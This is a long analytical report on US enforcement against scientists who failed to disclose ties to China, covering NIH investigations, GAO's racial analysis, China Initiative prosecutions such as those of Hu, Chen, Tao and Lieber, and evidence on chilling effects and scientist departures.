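In July 2026, a judge in Cook County, Illinois, refused to dismiss eight of the estate's nine claims, including false imprisonment, medical malpractice and discrimination by national origin. The Asian American Scholar Forum, which supports the family, treats the ruling as recognition of the merits of pursuing the claims (*Judge Largely Denies Northwestern’s Motion to Dismiss*, 2026). More than 1,000 academics had signed a letter in February calling for an apology and reforms. When deciding a motion to dismiss, a judge normally assumes that the alleged facts are true and asks only whether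 they would support a legal claim. The ruling therefore allows the two sides to gather evidence but does not establish what happened.

Nobody has published what NIH found about Wu's declarations, and the agency declined to comment to Feng. The estate calls the investigation baseless and stresses that no one ever charged her with anything. We can infer little from the lack of charges about whether she left something out, because prosecutors convicted only three of the roughly 236 scientists whom NIH found to have committed serious violations. The complaint is also imprecise in places. For example, it lists six NIH grants for Wu at the start of 2019, but by its own dates three of them began later, after the inquiry had started.

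Some of the problems exist regardless of who is right about the disclosures. NIH gives universities 30 to 60 days to answer a letter, but its published steps include no deadline for its own decision. Wu's case lasted almost five years. By the end, Northwestern was cutting her pay because she lacked funding, though its own ban on applications had helped cause that lack. The dean told her that NIH would not exonerate her, NIH relied on Northwestern's view of her standing, and she could not get a clear verdict from either.

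The estate also claims that other universities, including the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of California San Diego, helped scientists under investigation keep their laboratories and staff. If so, two people with similar omissions could have had very different outcomes because they worked for different employers. NIH doesn't publish outcomes by institution, so outsiders can't check how often that happened. It also doesn't count pay cuts or closed laboratories.

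### Race and the choice of cases

Of the 273 scientists in the contacted cases, 202 (74%) identified as Asian and 53 (19%) as white. Valdez and colleagues call the large share of Asian scientists "not surprising" given the Chinese government's well-known recruiting efforts. NIH says its oversight is based on "objective behaviors". GAO accepts that some Chinese programmes may target ethnically Chinese researchers in the United States, which would expose them to more allegations.

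In January 2026, GAO published a statistical analysis of 657 allegations that NIH had received from 2017 to 2024. China was the country of concern in 570 of them. After adjusting for citizenship and the year of the allegation, GAO found that the number of investigations differed significantly by race, with Asian scientists the largest group. GAO names a chi-square test, which does not normally adjust for other variables, so it is unclear how it made the adjustment. Neither the share of cases that ended in a serious violation nor the share that ended in dismissal or resignation differed significantly by race. GAO concluded that the data did not indicate discrimination in the outcomes of NIH's reviews.

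That conclusion is about what happened after someone made an allegation. It doesn't settle whether Asian scientists were more likely to face one because of their race. An invented example shows why. Suppose that 1,000 Asian and 1,000 white scientists have foreign ties, and that NIH examines many more of the Asian scientists, choosing at random within each group:

| | Asian scientists | White scientists |
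|---|---|---|
| With foreign ties | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| With a serious omission | 100 | 100 |
| Examined | 300 | 50 |
| Serious omissions found | 30 | 5 |
| Share of those examined | 10% | 10% |
| Serious omissions missed | 70 | 95 |

The violation rate is the same for both groups, yet an Asian scientist is six times as likely to be examined, and 95 of the 100 white scientists with omissions are not examined. These outcomes would pass GAO's test.

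A racial gap in who gets examined could also arise without anyone considering race. If NIH examined every scientist whose papers acknowledged a Chinese grant, and most of those scientists were Asian, most of its cases would involve Asian scientists. To tell these possibilities apart, GAO would have needed data on scientists whom nobody reported, including their race and foreign ties, but it had data only on people named in an allegation. Even if NIH had treated everyone with Chinese funding alike, that would not settle whether it should have looked so much harder for undeclared ties to China than to Germany.

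The equal outcomes are some evidence against one kind of bias. If NIH had pursued Asian scientists on weaker grounds, a larger share of their cases should have ended without a violation being found. But GAO's data are not well suited to testing this, because GAO counts an allegation as "no violation" if NIH never contacted the institution. The share of serious violations therefore depends partly on whom NIH chose to pursue. The test could also miss a moderate difference. If the racial mix of the 657 was similar to that of the contacted cases, the gap between Asian and white scientists would have had to be about nine percentage points to be statistically significant.

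Another problem is that NIH records race but not national origin. A scientist born in India and one born in China may both appear as Asian, although the complaints of discrimination mainly concern people of Chinese descent. The other four agencies that GAO examined had no usable data. GAO recommended that all five assess whether their safeguards against discrimination work. NIH agreed, and its parent department said an NIH office planned to review the agency's process. The Energy Department disagreed because it believed it had already designed its process to prevent discrimination.

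Critics also object to how NIH treated the omissions it found. JD Supra's *NIH Disavows China Initiative, Offers ‘Trusted Asians’ Support But Cases, Questions Linger* quotes one critic who argued that scientists did not understand they had to disclose foreign grants that hadn't come through their American university. He said the information was almost always elsewhere in the application, for example in a list of papers that acknowledged the grants. In his view, this proved that the scientists had nothing to hide and that NIH had been negligent.

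He has a point that the foreign ties were often visible, since NIH's own staff found half of the contacted cases by comparing grant documents with publications. A scientist trying to hide a grant would be unlikely to send NIH a paper that named it. But this argument does not apply to the scientists in Lauer's examples who denied their foreign contracts when their employers asked. It also does not overturn a finding of a serious violation, because such a finding does not require intent. Intent could affect the penalty, but NIH does not publish how many of the 122 people who lost or left their jobs had meant to conceal anything.

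## What happened when omissions were prosecuted as crimes?

Prosecutors failed to win a conviction in about half of the finished cases they brought against scientists over hidden ties to China. Some of these scientists had misled their employers. But leaving something off a form is a crime only if the person knows that the form is false and the falsehood could affect a government decision, and prosecutors often could not prove both.

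### The China Initiative and its drift

Attorney General Jeff Sessions announced the China Initiative in November 2018. According to AIP, the programme was meant to focus resources on overt or "non-traditional" espionage by the Chinese government. Non-traditional espionage could involve university researchers whom China had persuaded to pass on technology. Many of the programme's cases were uncontroversial, but those against academics caused an outcry because few alleged theft or spying. Prosecutors mostly accused the scientists of concealing Chinese ties from their employers and in grant proposals.

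Two of the best-known cases began as espionage investigations. The FBI found no espionage by Anming Hu in Tennessee or Franklin Tao in Kansas, and prosecutors then charged both men over undisclosed foreign ties. Theft of secrets is hard to prove, but an investigator with a foreign contract and a form that omits it already has the main evidence for a trial.

Andrew Lelling, the former US Attorney for Massachusetts, brought the charges against Gang Chen of MIT. In November 2021 he wrote that the programme had begun as sound policy but had "drifted and, in some significant ways, lost its focus", according to WORLD's *Aiming at China, hitting scientists*. He wanted the department to shut down parts of it.

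MIT Technology Review published a database of the programme's cases in December 2021. Its reporters started with the Justice Department's press releases and looked up the court documents. The two did not always match, as the reporters explained in The China Project's *Inside the DOJ’s China Initiative with the MIT Technology Review*. They added cases missing from the department's web page, including Gang Chen's. They counted 77 cases against 148 people, 88% of whom were of Chinese heritage. Only 19 of the cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act, the main federal law against stealing trade secrets.

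The reporters classed 23 of the 77 as research integrity cases, which were mainly about undeclared ties. They counted seven dismissals, one acquittal, six guilty pleas or convictions and eight pending cases. That adds up to 22, so one case falls outside all four groups. The eight scientists below had open cases at the time and appear to be the eight that the reporters counted as pending:

| Scientist | Institution | Outcome |
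|---|---|---|
| Charles Lieber | Harvard | Convicted, December 2021 |
| Gang Chen | MIT | Charges dropped, January 2022 |
| Simon Ang | Arkansas | Pleaded guilty to one false statement, January 2022 |
| Mingqing Xiao | Southern Illinois | Cleared of grant charges but convicted of tax and bank-reporting offences, May 2022 |
| Zhengdong Cheng | Texas A&M | Pleaded guilty to breaking NASA rules and falsifying documents, September 2022 |
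| Franklin Tao | Kansas | Last conviction reversed, July 2024 |
| Lin Yang | Florida | In China, not tried |
| Yanqing Ye | Boston University | In China, not tried |

With these results added, the 23 cases produced eight dismissals, two acquittals and ten convictions of some kind, including Xiao's. Two cases remain untried and one has no listed outcome. Prosecutors won convictions in ten of the 20 cases known to have finished, or 11 of 21 if the unlisted case also ended in a conviction. That record is poor by federal standards. The Pew Research Center found that 90% of all federal defendants in 2018 pleaded guilty and only 8% had their cases dismissed.

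### What prosecutors had to prove

Prosecutors mainly used two laws. One makes it a crime to lie in a matter within a federal agency's jurisdiction. Under the test in the Tenth Circuit's *United States of America v. Feng Tao* (2024), prosecutors must prove that the person knowingly and willfully made a material false statement on such a matter and knew it was false.

A statement is material if it could have influenced a decision the agency was trying to make. The official need not have believed the statement, or even read it, but there must be an actual decision. Suppose Professor Hale leaves the Shanghai post off an application to NSF. NSF is deciding whether to fund Hale, so the omission could easily be material. But if Hale has no application pending and leaves the post off an annual form that stays at the university, it is much harder to name a decision the omission could have affected.

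Knowledge is also hard to prove when the university signs the document sent to the agency. Prosecutors can charge a scientist with causing the university to make a false statement, but they must show that the scientist knew it was false. That may depend, for example, on whether a chemist understood a clause in a contract between the university and NASA.

The other law, on wire fraud, covers schemes that use electronic communications such as email to get money or property by deception, and carries up to 20 years in prison. Deceiving an agency without aiming to get its money or property isn't wire fraud. Most of the scientists had done the research they were paid for, so courts had to decide whether an agency could still be a victim of fraud.

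### Anming Hu

Hu, a nanotechnologist at the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, also had a part-time post at the Beijing University of Technology. *United States of America v. Anming Hu* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Tennessee, 2021) describes a contract for 2016 to 2018 that paid about 30,000 yuan (roughly $4,700) a month, depending on how much he worked, and required him to spend at least two months a year in Beijing.

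Every year the University of Tennessee gave its staff a form on outside interests, which included the question "Do you hold an office, directorship, or employment in an outside organization?" Hu answered no in 2013, 2015 and 2016, and answered no to a reworded version each year from 2017 to 2019. But whether he had to declare the post was disputed. The university's conflict-of-interest policy gave payments above $10,000 as an example of what to disclose, and its provost accepted that a summer job paying less than that would not be a conflict.

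The criminal charges concerned NASA, which by law may not fund collaboration with China or a Chinese-owned company. Prosecutors argued that Hu hid the Beijing post from the University of Tennessee, causing it to falsely assure NASA that it was complying with the law. They charged him with three counts of wire fraud and three of causing false statements, over two awards totaling $110,000.

The jury could not agree, and the judge declared a mistrial in June 2021. Prosecutors wanted to try Hu again, but on September 9 Judge Thomas Varlan acquitted him on every count.

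Varlan acquitted Hu of the fraud charges mainly because NASA had lost nothing. He relied on an earlier court's example of a man who wants change for a dollar and gets his neighbour to hurry over by telling her that his child is ill. The man has deceived her, but he has defrauded her only if the dollar he gives her for her four quarters is counterfeit. Hu had given NASA the research it paid for. An investigator from NASA's inspector general's office testified that Hu "did not steal money from NASA" and that the agency was satisfied with his work.

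Varlan also found no adequate evidence that Hu knew the NASA rule applied to his post. The contracts mentioned China and Chinese-owned companies but not universities. NASA had issued guidance that included Chinese universities, but prosecutors did not show that Hu had seen it. The university told NASA in its standard letter that it believed the restriction did not apply to faculty, staff and students from non-Chinese institutions, and a university official told Hu much the same by email.

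The strongest evidence against Hu was probably a set of emails in which a scientist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory told him to keep Chinese collaborators out of a proposal. Varlan accepted that Hu might have learned from them that he could not work with a Chinese university on the NASA project. But Hu had not done so, and the emails did not indicate that holding a post in Beijing would disqualify him. He had also sent letters from his Chinese collaborators to the laboratory, which suggests he was not trying to hide them. He first answered no on the university's form more than two years before he applied for any NASA money.

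The investigation also had problems. Hu's annual reports to Tennessee listed papers that named both his universities, but the lead FBI agent had not read all the reports. In late 2018, a university official heard of possible problems with Hu and asked the university's lawyers to check with federal agents before she signed the second NASA award. She was told to go ahead, and prosecutors later charged the emailing of that agreement as fraud. At trial, the FBI admitted it had put Hu under surveillance for two years after he refused to spy for the United States, according to Times Higher Education's *China spying case ends as US judge acquits Anming Hu*.

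The Supreme Court has since rejected the rule behind Varlan's main finding on fraud. *Kousisis et al. v. United States*, decided on May 22, 2025, concerned a painting contractor who won public work in Philadelphia by promising to buy supplies from a disadvantaged business, which only passed on invoices. The state was satisfied with the painting and lost no money, but the justices unanimously upheld the fraud convictions. The Congressional Research Service's *Kousisis v. United States and the Reach of Federal Fraud Statutes* (2025) explains that the injury in such cases is spending money in reliance on lies, even if the buyer gets full value.

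A prosecutor could now argue that NASA paid for research it would not have funded had it known about Hu's post in Beijing. That might defeat the argument that NASA got what it paid for, but the prosecutor would still have to prove that Hu knew the rule covered his post, so he might well be acquitted again. The lie must also be material, and the justices did not decide how important a lie must be to meet that test. Justice Neil Gorsuch worried that the majority opinion would allow federal fraud charges against a babysitter who hides a criminal record to get the job, even if she then looks after the children perfectly well.

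### Gang Chen

The FBI arrested Chen on January 14, 2021. The main document in his case was his 2017 application to renew a Department of Energy grant. It required information about his current and pending support and his professional background, and prosecutors alleged that he left out several posts and advisory roles in China. They charged him with wire fraud, making a false statement and failing to report a foreign bank account.

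Prosecutors also pointed to about $29 million in foreign funding, including $19 million from the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen. MIT's president replied that the Shenzhen money was for a collaboration between the two universities and was not Chen's own.

The case depended on what the Energy Department had required in 2017. According to news reports, its officials told prosecutors that Chen had not been required to list the posts and that listing them would not have affected the grant. If so, the application was not false in the way prosecutors alleged, and the omissions were not material.

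Prosecutors dropped all the charges on January 20, 2022. Rachael Rollins, by then the US Attorney for Massachusetts, said her office could no longer meet its burden of proof. "For 371 days, my family and I went through a living hell," Chen said, as quoted in Axios' *DOJ's China Initiative under scrutiny as cases fall apart* (2022). The main problem was how to read the agency's own form, so prosecutors might have avoided the case by getting a clear answer from the agency before the arrest.

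### Franklin Tao

Feng Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas, did much more to hide his foreign tie than Hu or Chen. His case began with a visiting scholar who was angry about the authorship of a paper. She threatened to report him to the FBI as a "tech spy" unless he paid her $300,000. When he ignored her, she sent an anonymous tip and later made more accusations while posing as other people. The FBI found no espionage, but it discovered Tao's connection with Fuzhou University in China.

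According to the trial judge's ruling in FindLaw's *United States of America v. Feng Tao*, China's education ministry had chosen Tao by January 2018 for the Changjiang Scholars programme, a talent programme that requires full-time work in China. Fuzhou's draft contract offered about $85,000 a year, $3 million for research and $1.5 million for equipment.

Tao recorded phone calls in which he discussed the offer. One professor told him there should be no problem if he was open with Kansas. Tao asked a colleague at Kansas about splitting his time, but said the job was in Germany. Fuzhou's president advised him not to leave any written trace of the post, "because that would be evidence". Tao asked a former student to pretend not to know about the award, and told his head of department that he was in Germany when he was in China. But prosecutors had no signed contract and no evidence that Fuzhou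 ever paid him.

The University of Kansas required its professors to declare each year any outside body for which they did work, paid or unpaid, that took time away from their university duties. In September 2018 Tao left that part of the form blank and certified the form as true and complete.

A jury convicted Tao in April 2022 of three counts of wire fraud and one false statement, and acquitted him on four other counts. That September, Judge Julie Robinson set aside the fraud verdicts. She agreed that Tao had been deceptive, but found that he had not obtained anyone's money or property through the deception. The University of Kansas had received his work, and the Energy Department and NSF had received the research they paid for. The Energy Department's programme manager testified that she would have wanted to know about foreign research support, but that checking whether he had a second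 job wasn't her role.

*Kousisis* probably matters less to Tao's case than to Hu's. The appeals court for Kansas had already allowed fraud convictions without a financial loss, and Robinson acquitted Tao under that rule because she found his deception had not induced anyone to pay him.

Only the blank form remained. On July 11, 2024, the Tenth Circuit reversed that conviction as well, by two votes to one, because of the order of events:

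| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2017 | Kansas applies to NSF for Tao's grant |
| December 2017 | Kansas applies to the Energy Department to renew another |
| By January 2018 | China's education ministry selects Tao |
| June 28, 2018 | NSF makes its award |
| September 18, 2018 | The Energy Department makes its award |
| September 25, 2018 | Tao submits the blank form to Kansas |

Tao submitted the form a week after the Energy Department made its award, and Kansas made no further applications for him, so the agencies had no funding decision left that the form could influence. Prosecutors also argued that the form had prevented Kansas from managing a conflict of interest on NSF's behalf. But NSF's policy covered only certain financial interests above $10,000, and prosecutors had not shown that Tao had such an interest. When prosecutors pointed out that the agencies later suspended his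 grants, the judges replied that the suspensions followed the indictment, and that the government "may not manufacture materiality by charging someone with a federal crime".

Judge Mary Briscoe dissented, arguing that Tao's time commitments mattered to agencies that were funding his research when he filed the form, and that earlier rulings did not require a proposal to be pending. Her point was sensible, since a funder still cares about a scientist's second job after making the award. But the majority found no evidence at trial that either agency required Kansas to report such a job during the grant.

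Prosecutors might have had a stronger case about two other documents. Tao sent NSF a list of his research support in May 2018 and sent the Energy Department a similar one in July. Neither list mentioned Fuzhou, and both went directly to the agencies before they had decided on the awards. The conviction that reached the appeals court concerned only the university's form.

### Charles Lieber

Lieber, the chair of Harvard's chemistry department, was the best-known defendant who was not of Chinese heritage. His connection with Wuhan University of Technology began in 2011. Prosecutors produced a Thousand Talents contract that offered him up to $50,000 a month, about $158,000 in living expenses and more than $1.5 million for a laboratory in Wuhan.

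Prosecutors charged Lieber with making one false statement to the government and causing Harvard to make another. The charges were not mainly about an omission from a grant application. In April 2018, Lieber told Defense Department investigators that he had never been asked to join the Thousand Talents programme. That autumn, NIH asked Harvard about his foreign ties. After speaking to Lieber, Harvard replied in January 2019 that he had never been in the programme and had no formal association with the Wuhan university after 2012.

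Prosecutors also charged him with filing false tax returns for 2013 and 2014 and failing to report a Chinese bank account. The jury saw the contract, his emails with Wuhan, and a video of his FBI interview after his arrest. In the interview, he admitted that he had brought home cash from Wuhan and had not been fully transparent with the earlier investigators.

The jury convicted him on all six counts on December 21, 2021, after less than three hours of deliberation. In April 2023 a judge sentenced him to the two days he had already spent in jail, six months of home confinement and a $50,000 fine.

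Investigators had asked Lieber about the programme directly, so prosecutors did not have to show that he had understood an ambiguous form. The tax charges also did not depend on whether an undeclared post could have influenced a grant. Lieber's conviction shows that the law could punish a scientist who lied when asked, but it is little guide to how a court would treat someone who had only left a post off a form.

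### What "wrongful prosecution" can mean

People who call these prosecutions wrongful may mean that the scientist was innocent, that the law did not support the charge, or that investigators made a serious mistake. More than one of these can be true of a case, and an acquittal doesn't show which ones apply.

Two prosecutions from before the China Initiative are clearer examples of mistakes by investigators. In 2014 agents arrested Sherry Chen, a hydrologist at the National Weather Service, on suspicion of taking restricted data about American dams and lying about it. Prosecutors dropped the charges the next year, before trial, and in 2022 the Commerce Department agreed to pay her about $1.8 million. In May 2015 prosecutors charged Xiaoxing Xi, a physicist at Temple University, with sending China the design of a pocket heater, a device used to make superconducting films. They dropped the case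 that September, after other experts explained that the drawings he had sent showed a different device.

The recorded calls show that Tao deceived the University of Kansas, but his deception did not meet the legal definition of the crimes that prosecutors charged. Chen's case seems to have failed because prosecutors misunderstood what the Energy Department required. In Hu's case, prosecutors could not show that he knew he was breaking the rule, and the lead agent admitted having little experience with federal grants.

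These differences mean that court outcomes don't reliably show whether a scientist's declaration was accurate. Tao's acquittal is not evidence that he filled in his form correctly, and the eight dismissals don't show that those scientists had nothing to declare. The guilty pleas are also uncertain evidence, because a defendant facing up to 20 years in prison on a fraud charge may plead guilty to a lesser one even with a reasonable defence.

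### The case for prosecuting

The Justice Department had successes under the same programme. In November 2021 a jury convicted Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, of plotting to steal aircraft engine technology from GE Aviation, and a judge later sentenced him to 20 years in prison. Another jury convicted Xiaorong You, a chemist, of stealing trade secrets about coatings for drink cans. Li Chen and Yu Zhou, a married couple who had worked at a children's hospital research institute in Ohio, pleaded guilty to conspiring to steal its trade secrets and sell them through a company in China. These cases support the programme's original aim, but they do not show that scientists with undeclared posts were likely to be stealing anything.

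Officials also had reasons to treat an undeclared post as more than a paperwork error. Keiser, NSF's research security chief, testified at Tao's trial that someone who hides a second laboratory might be doing the funded work there, with equipment NSF does not know about. NSF then cannot be sure that the research happened as described. She knew of no allegation that Tao had done this, but a funder can reasonably want to be able to check.

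Some scientists clearly knew what they were concealing. The FBI arrested Song Guo Zheng, a rheumatologist at Ohio State University, in Alaska as he prepared to board a flight to China. He pleaded guilty in 2020 to lying to federal agents about his ties to China, in a case involving about $4.1 million in NIH grants, and was sentenced to 37 months in prison. A clearer disclosure form probably would not have prevented this case.

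In February 2022, Matthew Olsen, the head of the Justice Department's National Security Division, ended the China Initiative after a three-month review. He had found no evidence that prosecutors acted out of bias. But he concluded that grouping the cases under China's name had created a harmful perception that the department applied lower standards to cases involving China and viewed people with family ties there with suspicion. He still regarded honest disclosure as a matter of national security.

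Olsen's division would now supervise research cases more closely, weighing the evidence of intent and materiality, and any connection with national or economic security, before choosing between criminal charges and civil or administrative penalties. The department did not drop its pending cases, and Tao went on trial a month later.

Senator Chuck Grassley, the senior Republican on the Judiciary Committee, asked the department to reconsider. According to Ambrose, Grassley thought it had acted unnecessarily to "accommodate unfounded perceptions". His complaint about dropping the name was reasonable if Olsen was right about bias. But Olsen was reviewing his own department and did not publish a comparison with people who had hidden ties to other countries, so his finding is only modest evidence that race played no part in the choice of cases. The failed prosecutions also gave the department a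 reason to change course, whether or not it had been biased.

### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

Some of the old cases would be easier to prosecute today. *Kousisis* removed the defence that an agency got good research for its money. The common forms also address several weaknesses in the cases against Hu, Chen and Tao. Scientists who sign them as part of an application would find it harder to argue that they did not know about the rule or that no decision was pending. The earlier acquittals are therefore a weak guide to how a court would treat the same omission on a form signed in 2026.

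The new disclosure forms have not yet led to many trials over omissions. Some of the better-known recent charges against Chinese researchers were for other conduct. In June 2025, for example, prosecutors charged Yunqing Jian, a plant scientist at the University of Michigan, over the smuggling of a crop fungus. She pleaded guilty that November to smuggling and to making false statements to investigators.

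Investigations can also have serious consequences without any charges. In March 2025 the FBI searched two homes belonging to Xiaofeng Wang, a computer scientist at Indiana University, without announcing any charges. The university dismissed him at about the same time. News reports linked the matter to a Chinese grant he had allegedly not declared.

Defence lawyers have reported more investigations of scientists in 2025 and 2026, few of which have led to charges so far. Their reports deserve some weight, because lawyers often hear about an investigation long before it reaches court. But they see only the people who seek their help, and more scientists may now call a lawyer as soon as a university or agency asks a question. The Justice Department does not publish a count of the scientists it investigates without charging, so outsiders can't tell how large the increase is.

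## Did enforcement drive away scientists who had done nothing wrong?

Enforcement probably drove away some scientists who had done nothing wrong, but nobody knows how many. Many scientists of Chinese descent in the United States were afraid, and there is fairly good evidence that scientists with Chinese colleagues won less funding and did less influential work after 2018. The evidence that investigations made people leave the country is much weaker. The best-known figure, a 75% rise in departures, is about what steady growth since 2010 would have produced anyway.

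NIH wanted scientists to give up secret second jobs. Its policy had a chilling effect if fear of investigation also led them to give up lawful work, such as a properly declared project with a laboratory in Wuhan.

### Fear

Xie, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Caught in the crossfire*, surveyed 1,304 US-based scientists of Chinese descent online between December 2021 and March 2022, around the time the Justice Department ended the China Initiative. The percentages have different bases:

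| Answer | Share | Base |
|---|---|---|
| Felt unsafe as an academic researcher | 51% | All respondents |
| Were unsure whether they felt safe | 21% | All respondents |
| Had considered leaving the United States | 61% | All respondents |
| Were afraid to conduct research | 42% | All respondents |
| Intended to avoid applying for federal grants | 45% | Past or present holders of federal grants |
| Feared legal liability for mistakes on forms | 84% | The 445 who intended to avoid federal grants |

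News reports often say that 72% did not feel safe, a figure that combines the first two rows. The 445 people avoiding grants were 34% of all respondents. Most of them feared making a mistake on a form, and NIH can count an honest mistake as a serious violation.

Respondents feared anti-Asian violence as well as investigations. When asked why they felt unsafe, 67% chose government investigations of Chinese-origin researchers and 65% chose anti-Asian hate and violence, according to Stanford SCCEI's *Reverse Brain Drain?*, a summary of the study. In the previous year, 83% had been insulted outside work.

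A bigger problem is that Xie and colleagues used a convenience sample, meaning people they could reach who chose to answer. The study's preprint, *Caught in the Crossfire* (2022), makes clear that the response rate is unknown. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 scientists feel unsafe, and that 20% of them answer a survey on the subject, compared with 5% of the rest. Then 80 scientists who feel unsafe would answer, along with 30 others. About 73% of respondents would feel unsafe, compared with 40% of all 1,000 scientists.

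In 2021, the University of Arizona and the Committee of 100, an organisation of prominent Chinese Americans, surveyed scientists with and without Chinese backgrounds and received 1,949 responses. Scientists of Chinese and other Asian descent reported far more racial profiling by the government, more trouble getting research funds and more fear of surveillance than non-Asian scientists did, according to Diverse: Issues In Higher Education. This makes it unlikely that Xie and colleagues had merely found worries common to all academics. But only 6.8% of the scientists contacted for the Arizona survey responded, and those who felt targeted may have been the most likely to reply.

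Considering leaving is also very different from leaving. In a 2025 poll by the journal Nature, three-quarters of the American researchers and graduate students who answered were considering leaving (Genetic Literacy Project, 2025). That poll was open to researchers of any background, so the 61% in the earlier survey is not exceptionally high.

### Papers, citations and grants

Studies of publications don't depend on who answers a survey. Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, studied lead researchers in the life sciences, most of whom work in fields that NIH funds. They compared 35,140 who had published with someone in China between 2010 and 2014 with 78,086 who had foreign co-authors but none in China. They then checked whether the first group's results changed more than the second's after the NIH investigations began, a method called difference-in-differences.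 The averages in their data show how it works:

| Average citations to a scientist's papers from each year | Co-authors in China | Other foreign co-authors |
|---|---|---|
| Papers from 2015 to 2018 | 383.8 | 114.0 |
| Papers from 2019 to 2021 | 147.4 | 47.9 |
| Later average as a share of the earlier one | 38.4% | 42.0% |

Citations fell in both groups because newer papers have had less time to be cited. If the scientists with co-authors in China had kept 42.0% of their earlier average, as the other group did, they would have had 161 citations instead of 147, a shortfall of about 9%. After adjusting for differences between the groups, Jia and colleagues estimated the shortfall at 10.5%. These scientists published almost as much as before, with only 2.1% fewer biomedical papers. Jia and colleagues could not tell whether the work had got worse or other scientists had become less willing to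 cite it.

Most of the scientists affected were probably innocent. By mid-2021, NIH had made contact about 214 cases, equal to 0.6% of the 35,140 scientists. Even if all 214 were among them and had stopped publishing entirely, they could explain only a small part of the fall. Some of the others may have made omissions that NIH never found, but having a Chinese co-author was not a violation. The fall was also no larger at universities with publicly known investigations than elsewhere.

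Jia and colleagues' interviews with 12 scientists help explain how the damage spread. NIH had suspended funding for two of them. Others had not been investigated but felt they had to choose between American grants and Chinese colleagues, because any reporting mistake might bring intense scrutiny. Giving up those colleagues also meant losing equipment, laboratories and a way to recruit graduate students. Scientists of Chinese heritage felt this pressure more strongly. But in the publication data, total citations fell by similar amounts for Asian and non-Asian scientists with Chinese co-authors. Citations to papers funded by NIH or by China fell more for the Asian scientists.

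Scientists with Chinese co-authors also lost funding. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) matched 6,926 US scientists across science and engineering who had at least three papers with Chinese co-authors to 13,685 similar scientists whose foreign co-authors all worked outside China. After 2019, those with Chinese co-authors received 17.5% less federal funding a year than the comparison group. They were also more likely to change topics, often before they won a new grant. Those who changed topics generally lost less money, but switching did not protect Asian scientists, junior scientists or people in sensitive fields such as nanotechnology.

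The grant records do not show whether these scientists applied less often or agencies turned them down more often. The survey by Xie and colleagues suggests that some stopped applying. According to Chemistry World, Asian American researchers' applications to NSF fell by 28% between 2011 and 2020, compared with 17% for all researchers. Part of that decline may have come before 2018.

There is also evidence that reviewers disfavor proposals with partners in China. *Geopolitics in the Evaluation of International Scientific Collaboration* (Furnas, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which US policymakers and US-based scientists judged research proposals that differed only in where a key collaborator worked. Both groups were less willing to support a proposal if the collaborator was in China rather than Germany, and more of them wanted conditions attached. Asian scientists showed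 the same preference. A scientist who applied for funding and fully declared a partner in China could therefore still lose the money because of that partner.

The effects reached researchers in China, most of whom had no American disclosure forms to fill in. In *Scientific Isolation?* (2025), Aghion, Antonin and colleagues compared researchers in China who had worked heavily with Americans but not Europeans with those who had done the reverse. Relative to the second group, citations to the first group's work fell by 6% after 2018, and the number of papers it published in top journals fell by about 9%. The declines were largest for the most productive researchers and in fields that Americans dominated.

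Aghion and colleagues also estimate that without the new American restrictions, Chinese researchers would have published about 72,000 papers in top journals in 2021 instead of 60,000. This rough calculation in effect assumes that losing an American co-author meant losing the whole paper. They acknowledge that a similar study by Li and Wang found a considerably smaller effect on individual researchers.

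*Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) found little or no fall in output among researchers in China who relied on American science. That finding and the results above may both be right, because the paper defined reliance by citations, comparing researchers who mainly cited American work with those who mainly cited British work. A chemist in Nanjing who loses an American co-author can still read American papers.

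Flynn and colleagues found that researchers in the United States with Chinese names became 8–11% less productive than similar colleagues and were 10% more likely to stop publishing.

Some collaborations ended because of the China Initiative. In the Arizona survey, 16% of the scientists who had recently done research involving China had ended or suspended a collaboration early. Of these, 61% said they did so to keep their distance from Chinese colleagues because of the programme, which was the most common reason. If respondents were typical, about one in ten scientists doing such research ended or suspended a collaboration for this reason. Joint US–Chinese research on critical technologies peaked in 2019 and then fell, according to ASPI's *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, although the United States is still China's largest research partner.

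An accusation can reduce a scientist's work long after prosecutors drop the charges. Before his arrest, the Temple University physicist Xiaoxing Xi had 15 people working on nine federal projects. By 2023 he had one project and one person helping him.

### Departures

Xie and colleagues tracked departures using the affiliations scientists listed on their papers. They searched Microsoft Academic Graph, a database of more than 200 million papers, for authors with Chinese surnames who first published from a US institution and later from one abroad. They counted 19,955 between 2010 and 2021, with the yearly number rising from 900 to 2,621. The share of those leaving who went to China rose from 48% in 2010 to 67% in 2021.

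The 75% figure comes from the study's supplement, which Chemistry World quotes as describing a departure rate "75% higher" in the last three years. This probably compares the average for 2019 to 2021 with the average for the nine years before. If so, it is weak evidence that departures accelerated, because steady growth would have produced almost the same difference. Departures rose from 900 to 2,621 in 11 years, an average of about 10.2% a year. If they had grown at that rate every year, they would have averaged 1,370 a year from 2010 to 2018 and 2,386 a year from 2019 to 2021, which is 74% higher.

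The total also suggests that departures did not grow slowly until 2018 and then jump. That pattern would have produced fewer departures over the whole period than the roughly 19,500 expected from steady growth, but the actual total was slightly higher.

The preprint's separate counts of moves to China also show no jump:

| Year | Moves to China | Rise over three years |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 715 | |
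| 2018 | 1,062 | 49% |
| 2021 | 1,490 | 40% |

These counts are somewhat lower than the published percentages imply. Departures rose at least as fast before the China Initiative as after it. Enforcement could still have mattered if departures would otherwise have slowed, for example because the pandemic made it harder to move, but we cannot tell from the counts alone whether they would have.

The number of people who could leave was also growing. *Recent insights into the impact of geopolitical tensions* (2024) covers 1,078 computer science professors of Chinese descent in the United States, whose number had grown by around 10% a year since 2000. If growth was similar in other fields, an individual scientist's chance of leaving may hardly have changed. The growth figure is probably too high, though, because it excludes professors who worked there in earlier years but have since left.

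Shared names cause errors here too. *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* (2025) notes that a database that merges two people can count someone who stayed as an emigrant, and that the risk is greater for authors with many papers. As its title suggests, many scientists leave without being investigated, so a count of departures needs a comparison group.

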